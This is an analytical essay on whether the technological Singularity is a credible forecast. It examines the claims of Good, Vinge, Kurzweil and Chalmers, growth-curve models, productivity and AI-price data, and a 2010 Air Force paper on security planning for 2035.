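# Is the Singularity a Credible Forecast? Accelerating Technology, Human Dependence and Security Planning for 2035

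## What the Singularity thesis claims

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that the Singularity would occur in 2045.

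Five years later the idea appeared in *Toward Cyber Omniscience* (2010), a research paper on deterring cyber attacks in 2035 that William Jensen, a US Air Force colonel, wrote for the Air War College. Jensen reported that some established futurists see rapid technological change and human dependence on technology "converging to a state of being known as the Singularity". That forecast, usually dated to about 2045, is the Singularity thesis. In a footnote Jensen credits it to a lecture that the futurist John Smart gave in autumn 2009 to students of Blue Horizons, an Air Force programme of long-range studies.

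One lecture is weak support for so large a claim. The choice of lecturer also matters, because Smart uses "Singularity" to mean acceleration across technology as a whole, while other authors use it more narrowly for machines that design better machines. Anyone who asks whether the Singularity is credible first has to decide which meaning they are asking about.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The passage is a single sentence paraphrasing the conversation, and it gives no date or mechanism and does not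 mention intelligent machines. Ulam also described von Neumann's record as a forecaster. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War and about its military course were right, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that with much more money, engineers could raise this to the level of a baby, and with a little more, to that of a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) generalizes the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however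 clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People would not need to invent anything after the first one, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

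Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word into general use. In a 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length, he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a place nobody can see into. Ten years later came the paper that spread the idea. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

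- computers that become superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up"
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Three of the four depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on hardware's steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely.

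Kurzweil's version is broader. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so grows exponentially. He expects people to merge with machines, physically or functionally, until human beings are mostly technological with some biology left over. Jensen took his definition of the Singularity from Kurzweil, and the implants throughout Jensen's picture of 2035 belong to the same vision.

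### Three claims under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity". One of them, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Most uses fall into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described the same three in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and distinguished a modest version of each from a strong one.

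Kurzweil and Smart claim that technological change is accelerating. The modest version of this claim is that existing technology speeds up the development of new technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. The strong version is that change follows curves so smooth that a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's claim, the prediction horizon, has a modest and a strong version. The modest version is that a world containing minds smarter than ours will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that nobody can predict anything about that world, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who knew where it would move could play chess at its level.

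Good claimed that AI systems that design better AI systems would produce runaway progress, called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's modest version also includes people with brain implants who design better ones. In his strong version, each improvement would lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This process would quickly reach superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the most capable human.

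The philosopher David Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for this last claim. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) also notes a stricter use, closer to the mathematical one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the entire infinite series fits into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence but not very large increases before the limit, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near that limit.

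Any of the three claims could be true without the others. Technology could keep accelerating without an explosion. Vinge thought that von Neumann had only this normal progress in mind. Vinge himself would not call it a Singularity, because "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Superhuman machines could also arrive without any acceleration. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. People notice little for years, until machine intelligence passes through the narrow range of human ability and the steady rise looks like a sudden leap. A prediction horizon doesn't require a superhuman mind either, since very rapid change of any kind could make the future impossible to predict.

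Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, argued that all careful accounts of a Singularity by mid-century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This fairly describes what the main authors believe, but one can accept some of these claims without the others. Eden's own report includes the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity because, on a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity. Eden also found that "Singularity" is used for two very different futures. In one, superintelligent machines threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and escape disease and ageing. Critics and journalists regularly confuse the two.

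The strong claims tend to contradict one another, as Yudkowsky points out in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For example, one could extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. That contradicts the strong horizon claim, under which no such prediction is possible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should outpace the old curve once faster minds do the designing.

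Vinge had the same trouble within a single paper. He wrote that at the Singularity "our old models must be discarded", yet he went on to describe minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth and live as long as the universe can be made to last. He admitted that he had only analogies to go on.

Transpolitica responds to this problem with an analogy. Suppose a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but the result will clearly be devastating. In the same way, one might know that superintelligence would change everything without knowing how. The analogy successfully defends the modest horizon claim, but it doesn't support detailed descriptions of what lies beyond the horizon. If nothing beyond the horizon could be predicted, a security planner would have nothing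 to plan for.

Jensen's paper opens with a short story set in 2035. A young woman named Eve is walking in Montana, where her city keeps the air at 72.1°F by popular vote, when she finds that a hacker has erased her digital identity. If the Singularity lies beyond 2045, as Jensen says when he introduces Kurzweil, Eve lives before it, and a forecaster might hope to predict what her world will be like. But Jensen also writes "As we approach Singularity in 2035", which could mean that the Singularity comes in that year or only that it will be close by then. The date matters because the closer the Singularity is to 2035, the less anyone can claim to know about life in that year.

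### The argument in six premises

Jensen never sets the argument out in steps. Drawn together from his paper and from the authors behind it, it runs like this:

1. Technological change is accelerating and will go on doing so.
2. AI that improves AI will add to the acceleration.
3. Separate technologies reinforce one another.
4. People come to depend on technology until they merge with it.
5. Together these developments transform human life irreversibly by about 2045.
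6. Enough of this arrives by 2035 to matter for security.

Premise 1 is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which has three parts in Sandberg's summary. People use the better methods from one stage of progress to create the next stage, success draws in more resources, and a different method takes over when one exhausts its potential. Kurzweil's projections depend heavily on the third part, because it lets him extend a trend past the physical limits of any single technology.

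Premise 2 is central for Good and Vinge but barely figures in Jensen. He describes exponential advances, battlefield robots, brain implants and a surveillance system that runs with little human involvement, but says almost nothing about AI that designs better AI. On Good's account, premise 2 could support most of the thesis by itself, since an ultraintelligent machine would transform society whether or not anyone had an implant. Jensen in effect omits this premise, so his case depends entirely on trend curves, on technologies helping one another, and on people's readiness to adopt them.

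The technologies in premise 3 are genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, which the journalist Joel Garreau groups under the acronym GRIN in his book *Radical Evolution*. Jensen calls these four the cornerstone of the Singularity because they connect people and machines and each can multiply the effect of the others.

The word "until" in premise 4 links dependence on technology to merging with it. People depend on a technology when losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never adopted it, because the alternatives or the skills have gone. Most city dwellers depend on the electricity grid in this sense without having merged with it. Jensen's evidence is how quickly people took up the internet and the mobile phone, plus an experimental artificial retina that let a blind woman see light again. Only the retina is relevant to merger rather than adoption, and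 it restored part of a lost sense in one patient.

Premise 5 contains the conclusion and the date. Its weak point is the word "irreversibly", because farming and electricity arguably met that condition long ago. The premise makes a new claim only if it refers to a change beyond those. Vinge identifies that change as the arrival of superhuman minds, while Kurzweil identifies it as the end of mainly biological humanity.

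Premise 6 is less closely tied to premise 5 than it looks. Jensen worries that a lone attacker could use advanced technology to threaten national survival, and his remedy is near-total surveillance of cyberspace. That danger requires capable attackers and a society that cannot do without its networks, so it could be real in 2035 even if no Singularity ever comes. Conversely, Kurzweil could be right about 2045 even if there is little sign of it in 2035, because a process that keeps doubling grows most at the end. If a technology doubles in power every two years, it will have one thirty-second of its 2045 power in 2035.

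### What would make it a credible forecast

A forecast is a claim that a defined event will happen by a stated date, with a stated or implied probability. A credible one passes five tests:

1. It names a defined event, so that people who disagree beforehand could agree afterwards on whether it happened.
2. It gives a date.
3. It gives a probability, or wording from which a reader can infer one.
4. It rests on a mechanism, with evidence that the mechanism operates.
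5. Comparable forecasts have a good record.

The first three make a forecast checkable, and a reader can apply them to the authors above with nothing more than their own words.

| Author | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, in Ulam's paraphrase | An "essential singularity" in history | None | None |
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | More probable than not |
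| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | High: "surprised" otherwise |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI, then the Singularity | 2029, then 2045 | A firm date for each |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI | Before 2100 | Somewhere over one-half |
| Jensen | The Singularity, with precursors | Beyond 2045, precursors by 2035 | None |

Good's forecast does very well on these three tests, but the century ended without the machine he predicted. His clear wording made the error visible, which is useful, but only the mechanism and the record can give a reader grounds for belief. Transpolitica argues that a likelihood of arrival by a given date is far preferable to a firm prediction, because software breakthroughs follow no simple curve and progress needs a stable society. Chalmers comes closest to giving such a likelihood, though he adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters,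 a lack of desire to build such machines, or active prevention. Such a condition is legitimate as long as the forecaster states it in advance.

The first test is now the difficult one. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of its rival Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun that year. Altman also described the change as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. If so, it is hard to say what observation would count against his claim. Good and Vinge did name something observable, whether or not their dates were right.

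Much of the disagreement over the Singularity also comes from confusing "possible", "plausible" and "probable". An event is possible if neither logic nor physics rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a route to it and offer evidence for the steps. It is probable if it is more likely than not to happen by the date given. Infinite intelligence in 2045 is impossible, but minds well beyond the human level are possible if Chalmers is right about how far brains fall short of the physical limits. Showing that such minds are probable by 2045 takes evidence about rates of progress, which arguments about physical limits cannot supply. An event does not have to be probable to justify planning for it. Chalmers thinks that even a small chance of a Singularity would justify thinking about how to influence it, and governments already prepare for many disasters that they do not expect.

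Planners use scenarios for that purpose. A scenario is a description of a possible future, not necessarily a likely one, against which they test their plans. (The researchers Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted AI predictions into types, use the word for a conditional prediction: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Such a prediction can be false, whereas a planner's scenario is judged only by its usefulness.) Garreau offers three scenarios for the GRIN technologies. In Heaven and Hell, the technology develops with little or no human control, with good results in the first and bad results in the second. In Prevail, people continue to shape it.

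Jensen alternates between describing a scenario and making a forecast. He introduces the world of 2035 as one that "could emerge", but within a few pages he writes that most personal information "will be readily available" through devices like Eve's implant. By the end of his survey of technology, the conditions for the Singularity appear to be on their way by 2035. His recommendations depend on the forecast. He wants government policy to guarantee access to every area of cyberspace, and a state needs some reason to expect one particular future over the others if it is to rewrite its laws for it.

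## Is technological change accelerating?

Premise 1 of the Singularity thesis is that technological change is accelerating and will continue to do so. In a weak sense, anything that grows by a constant percentage accelerates, because it adds more each year than it did the year before, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. In a stronger sense, a quantity accelerates only if the percentage itself rises. Much of the evidence people offer for premise 1 supports only the weak sense.

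### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out his argument at length in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The feedback he describes is clearest in computing, where engineers use computers built with existing chips to design new ones, and falling prices attract more spending. Kurzweil sees biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process. By his account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. He writes that a major technological change took a century or two in 1000 AD, but only a few years by 2001.

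He expressed the feedback in a small mathematical model. The computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the percentage growth rate of knowledge grow exponentially too, producing a "double exponential". (The last formula in his derivation grows more slowly than a double exponential, because its exponent is proportional to the square of time, but his starting equations do produce one.) The model assumes that a given amount of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries become harder to make, the conclusion doesn't follow.

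No single technology can keep growing exponentially, as Kurzweil acknowledges. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. In his view, overall growth remains exponential because new technologies keep replacing old ones.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing costs. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil's points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth at a constant rate would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966,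 and about every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

These data show acceleration in the strong sense in a measurable quantity over most of a century. But they cover only that quantity, and four past shifts from one method to the next don't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil expects more shifts because he thinks an evolutionary process draws on its own growing stock of tools and the variety of its surroundings, neither of which is near a limit. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing but thinks nobody will come close to it this century.

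### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most famous claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. It reaches this figure by assuming only that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives a total for the century of 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

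Kurzweil seems to have calculated it this way, because the same method gives another of his figures, that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years. The first decade supplies 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the next five calendar years another 40. The method overstates the total because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 years of progress take about 30 calendar years. The difference matters little, because either total would be astonishing.

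The assumed doubling is much harder to defend. *How Much Progress?*, a short post from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), applies it to the past. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, it grows by about 7% a year, and humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in all its earlier history. The post concludes that this can't be right.

Kurzweil's partial answer is that the rate of progress doubled more slowly in the past, which leaves more of the total for earlier periods. He estimates that the entire twentieth century produced about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. But if the rate doubled during the 1990s, that decade alone supplied between 5 and 10 of those 25 years, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the century's progress. That may be true of computing, but it is hard to believe of medicine or transport, because antibiotics and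 the aeroplane arrived decades earlier.

"Years of progress" can also mean different things. According to the summary of *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a public talk, the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to the last 10,000 years. This is far weaker than the similar claim in the essay, which means 10,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Progress over the actual last 10,000 years was mostly very slow. With steady doubling, the next 90 years would bring hundreds of times as much progress as all of earlier history.

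To confirm any of these figures, someone would have to define a year of progress at the rate of 2000. That is possible for a single quantity, such as the price of a calculation or of reading a genome. Defining it for progress in general would require an agreed list of weighted indicators, fixed before anyone looked at the results. Kurzweil offered no such list, so nobody can say whether the world made a century of progress in his 25 calendar years, which ended in January 2026.

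### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Three growth curves recur in arguments about the Singularity. In the formulas below, X is the quantity that grows, X₀ is its starting value and t is time.

- **Exponential growth:** dX/dt = rX, so X = X₀e^(rt). The percentage rate r stays constant.
- **Hyperbolic growth:** dX/dt = gX², so X = X₀/(1 − gX₀t). The percentage rate gX rises with X.
- **Logistic growth:** dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K), so X = K/(1 + (K/X₀ − 1)e^(−rt)). The percentage rate falls towards zero as X approaches the ceiling K.

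Only hyperbolic growth has a true mathematical singularity. When t reaches 1/(gX₀), the formula divides by zero and X becomes infinite. Under exponential growth, X becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

Sandberg discusses a more general equation for the growth of knowledge, dX/dt = gX^φ, in which φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If it is even slightly above 1, knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time. If it is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. Much of the dispute over premise 1 is in effect about the value of φ.

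Kurzweil explained in a 2006 response to the essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that he named the Singularity after the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not after a mathematical point of infinity. His double exponential grows at a rising percentage rate but never becomes infinite, and in a 2001 essay he wrote that growth rates would "remain finite". So nothing in the curve marks out 2045, and his dates come from thresholds he chose. In the 2001 essay, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049.

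The three curves can be hard to tell apart while growth is still under way. In the example below, all of them start at 1. One doubles every year, another grows equally fast at first but has a ceiling of 1,000, and the third is hyperbolic and becomes infinite in year 16.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.7 |
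| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 16 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | Infinite |

After five years the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most data on technology. After ten years the exponential is twice the logistic, and after fifteen it is more than thirty times as large. The hyperbolic curve stays below the other two until just before it becomes infinite.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) calculated that the exponential is 15% above the logistic curve once the logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling. In the example, this happens soon after year 7. Anyone who needs a gap of that size to tell the curves apart has fewer than three doublings left before the ceiling. Early data also don't help a critic show that a ceiling exists, or where it is. With a ceiling of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the value in year 5 would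 be 32 instead of 31.

World population followed a hyperbolic trend until the 1970s. Sandberg reviews a model of this growth by the economist Michael Kremer, in which more people produce more inventions, and inventions let the Earth support more people. Population in the model grows at a rate proportional to its square, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg thinks such models are still useful because they can fit the past well, and a predicted infinity can be a sign that some other factor is about to take over.

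### Modis on S-curves and milestones

Modis argues that real-world growth is never exponential for long, because anything that grows in competition for limited resources follows an S-curve, as rabbits in a fenced field do. Total US oil production fits an exponential well from 1859 to 1951 and then falls below it. He also claimed that a logistic curve fits US economic output about three times better than an exponential, and forecast that output growth would slow progressively from 2013.

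Kurzweil replies that new S-curves replace old ones. Modis, who has studied such successions, answered in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011) that periods of slow growth separate the curves. In his 2012 chapter, he added that a larger S-curve encloses each series of small ones and also levels off. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

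If so, Modis needs a reliable way to locate ceilings, and his record is poor. In 2005 he fitted a logistic curve to internet use and concluded that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put US use at about 92% and still rising. Modis had presented the forecast as notional, but this should have been one of the easier cases, because a share of a population cannot exceed 100%.

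The two men also disagree about history, even though they use some of the same data. To show that change is speeding up, Kurzweil drew on 28 milestones that Modis had compiled, from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains how he scored them. He combined lists from thirteen sources, grouped events that fell close together, and assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. He defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one. With importance held equal, the added complexity is one divided by that time, so it rises by definition when milestones are closer together.

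Modis then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the scores. Both fit about equally well except at the most recent point, where the exponential is too high, so the choice between them depends heavily on one data point. The logistic curve puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential puts the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. In the exponential forecast, each gap is a little less than half the one before. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite length of time, so the world would have passed infinitely many milestones by about 2022. A curve that is exponential when plotted by milestone number becomes hyperbolic when plotted by date.

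That didn't happen, and Modis reported that he had seen none of the five. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a new milestone, the arrival of AI in 2023, ten years earlier than Modis had forecast. He now expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. The exponential forecast fared worse, but the scoring is open to doubt because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. His list has none between the internet and AI, which leaves out smartphones and gene editing. For the new study he combined 128 entries from several lists, including one by a Nobel laureate and another by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

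A deeper problem with every list of this kind is that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone would make milestones seem to crowd towards the present. Modis raised this possibility in 2012, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He now thinks that the effect is small if the list includes only the most important events, and that his fit depends mainly on the period since the Renaissance, which is too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major event. This is a fair reply about forgetting, but it doesn't address the concern that people today may overrate what has happened in their own lifetimes.

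### Are discoveries getting harder?

The physicist Jonathan Huebner avoided some of these problems in 2005 by dividing the number of innovations by the number of people. He concluded that the rate of innovation was falling. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) cites his work but wrongly describes a decline in the number of patents since the second half of the nineteenth century. Patents per head fell, but the total rose greatly.

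The two measures bear on different parts of Kurzweil's argument. World population was about 1.2 billion in 1850 and more than five times that when Huebner wrote, so innovation per head could have halved while total innovation more than doubled. His finding is compatible with faster change overall. It is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's feedback, since people with better tools should each be able to invent more. Huebner's count also relied on someone's selection of important innovations, so his result has some of the same weaknesses as Modis's milestones.

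*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, used better data to measure research productivity, meaning how much growth a given amount of research effort yields. According to Fisher and Severini, the paper found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. It fell in research on computer chips, agriculture and cancer, so the decline isn't confined to one ageing technology.

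Even if research productivity halves every 13 years, progress can continue at the same percentage rate as long as research effort doubles over the same period. Moore's law survived for decades in roughly this way. In Sandberg's equation, this corresponds to φ below 1, with a growing number of researchers making up the difference. Kurzweil can point out that his law includes this, because success draws in more resources. But progress then depends mostly on those extra resources, and the supply of human researchers can't keep doubling once population levels off. Without another source of research effort, such as AI, exponential progress would eventually slow.

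In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect this pattern. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make the next advance, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They applied it mainly to the brain, arguing that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI without the right software, and that writing this software would require a deep understanding of human thought, which does not improve exponentially.

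Kurzweil replied that the brain is less complicated than it looks. The genome contains far less information than a full description of an adult brain's connections would, so he argued that much of the brain must consist of simple patterns repeated many times. Researchers could then learn the patterns without tracing every connection.

Neither side foresaw how AI would advance. Large models trained on text came to answer PhD-level science questions, though their developers had neither a complete theory of human thought nor a copy of the brain. This weakens the complexity brake as an argument about AI. It still has force in biology and medicine, and Bloom's results on cancer research fit it.

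### Productivity and the price of AI

If technology as a whole were accelerating strongly, the effect should appear in economic data. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it already did. He wrote that US output per worker had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and then by 2.4%, and that growth had reached 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He believed the trends behind productivity were "just beginning this explosive phase". That explosion did not happen, and Fisher and Severini instead describe a slowdown in productivity growth across most industrialized countries over the past several decades. The slowdown has lasted long enough for economists to develop a literature on its causes.

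Kurzweil objected in advance that official statistics miss improvements in quality. He cited an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that existing goods had been getting better by 1.5% a year, while the official figures allowed for only 0.5%. Even if that is right, it raises growth by one percentage point in every year and leaves the trend as flat as before. Growth would be accelerating only if the error itself grew every year, and by more than the measured slowdown.

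The economist William Nordhaus devised more systematic tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth keeps accelerating only if computing and information can easily replace labour and ordinary goods. If they can't, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever improves slowly, and those sectors hold back overall growth. An economy approaching a singularity should therefore show signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Nordhaus found that most of the signs were missing and concluded that the Singularity was not near. His data predate the current AI boom, so they can't rule out a change since then, but the tests are worth repeating because they specify what an approaching singularity would look like.

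AI itself is improving very quickly by several measures, including the length of the tasks that models can complete. The most useful measure for judging acceleration is price. Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Their article, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarizes a longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026). They found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

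Roodman and Bye found no other transformative technology that had become cheaper as quickly as AI. By their estimate, its price fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing. This speed also undermines Modis's 2012 argument that once a technology begins to affect society seriously, it can grow at most about 14-fold before it reaches its ceiling. AI now comes close to that in a single year.

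Even so, the evidence supports a very high rate but not a rising one. Coarser data going back to November 2021 suggest about the same rate over the whole five years. For any one level of performance, the fall in price slows from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, the early falls partly reflect shrinking profit margins. Together, the results look like fast exponential growth made up of many curves that each flatten out.

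The rate also depends on what one measures. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the typical fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work on two mathematics tests, where the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.23-fold on the other. Roodman and Bye caution that tests are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A model that answers exam questions for almost nothing may still need repeated attempts and human checking in real work.

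Part of the recent growth in AI also comes from buying more hardware. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 (*Our latest work*) that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, had grown 4.6-fold. This fits the part of Kurzweil's law in which success attracts money. But spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely unless the economy also starts to grow much faster.

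### Can anyone measure technology as a whole?

The answer to whether change is accelerating depends on the quantity.

| Quantity | Recorded behaviour | Accelerating in the strong sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar, 1910 to 2001 | Doubling time fell from three years to about one | Yes |
| Cost of a given AI score, 2021 to 2026 | Falls about 13-fold a year | No, but the rate is very high |
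| World population | Hyperbolic until the 1970s, then slower | No longer |
| Research productivity | Halves about every 13 years | No, it is falling |
| Productivity growth in industrialized countries | Slower over several decades | No |

Anyone who generalizes from such a list to "technology" has to decide how much each item counts. The American historian Henry Adams in effect counted only coal. According to Fisher and Severini, he began in 1904 with the rate at which coal production doubled, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought itself, and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal was a reasonable choice at the time because it powered almost everything new. Kurzweil gives computing a similar place in his argument for a similar reason.

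Economists weight goods by what people pay for them, which at least prevents forecasters from choosing the weights themselves. But a technology loses weight as it becomes cheap. If the price of a calculation falls a thousandfold and people buy a thousand times as many, total spending stays the same and doesn't reflect the increase. Adjusting for prices corrects some of this, but only for goods that existed in both periods. Productivity growth therefore probably understates progress, but it is still the closest thing to an overall measure, and it has not accelerated.

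Fast progress in one field can also leave overall progress almost unchanged. Fisher and Severini describe research by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on "bottlenecks", in which slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that relies on it. If AI can propose a thousand new drugs in a day but clinical trials still take years, patients will get new drugs only as fast as the trials can test them.

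Premise 1 is therefore well supported for computing and AI, where growth is extremely fast even when its percentage rate is steady. For technology in general, there is no agreed unit of progress, and the best available substitutes are evidence against acceleration. Kurzweil's case for 2045 requires progress in computing to spread to the slower fields, which could happen if AI took over the research in those fields, along with the work of improving AI.

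## Could AI that improves AI cause runaway progress?

Premise 2 of the Singularity thesis is that using AI to improve AI will add to the acceleration. This is already happening in a modest sense, because AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and find better ways of training the next model. The dispute is over whether the feedback could sustain itself. If each improvement sped up the next without any increase in human effort or computing power, better software alone could produce years of progress in months. Otherwise, AI is another useful research tool, as computers have long been for chip designers.

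### From Good's argument to Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. But an explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself, which is a stronger requirement than outdoing human engineers. Chalmers closes this gap by pointing out that if people designed the first such machine, it is among the machines people can design. Because it designs better than people do, it can design a machine better than any of those, including itself.

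Chalmers then restates the argument using three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

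Each premise assumes that no defeater intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed without supporting a date of 2045.

For premise 1, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Premise 2 depends on whether improving the method that produces human-level intelligence would produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Machine learning is different because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

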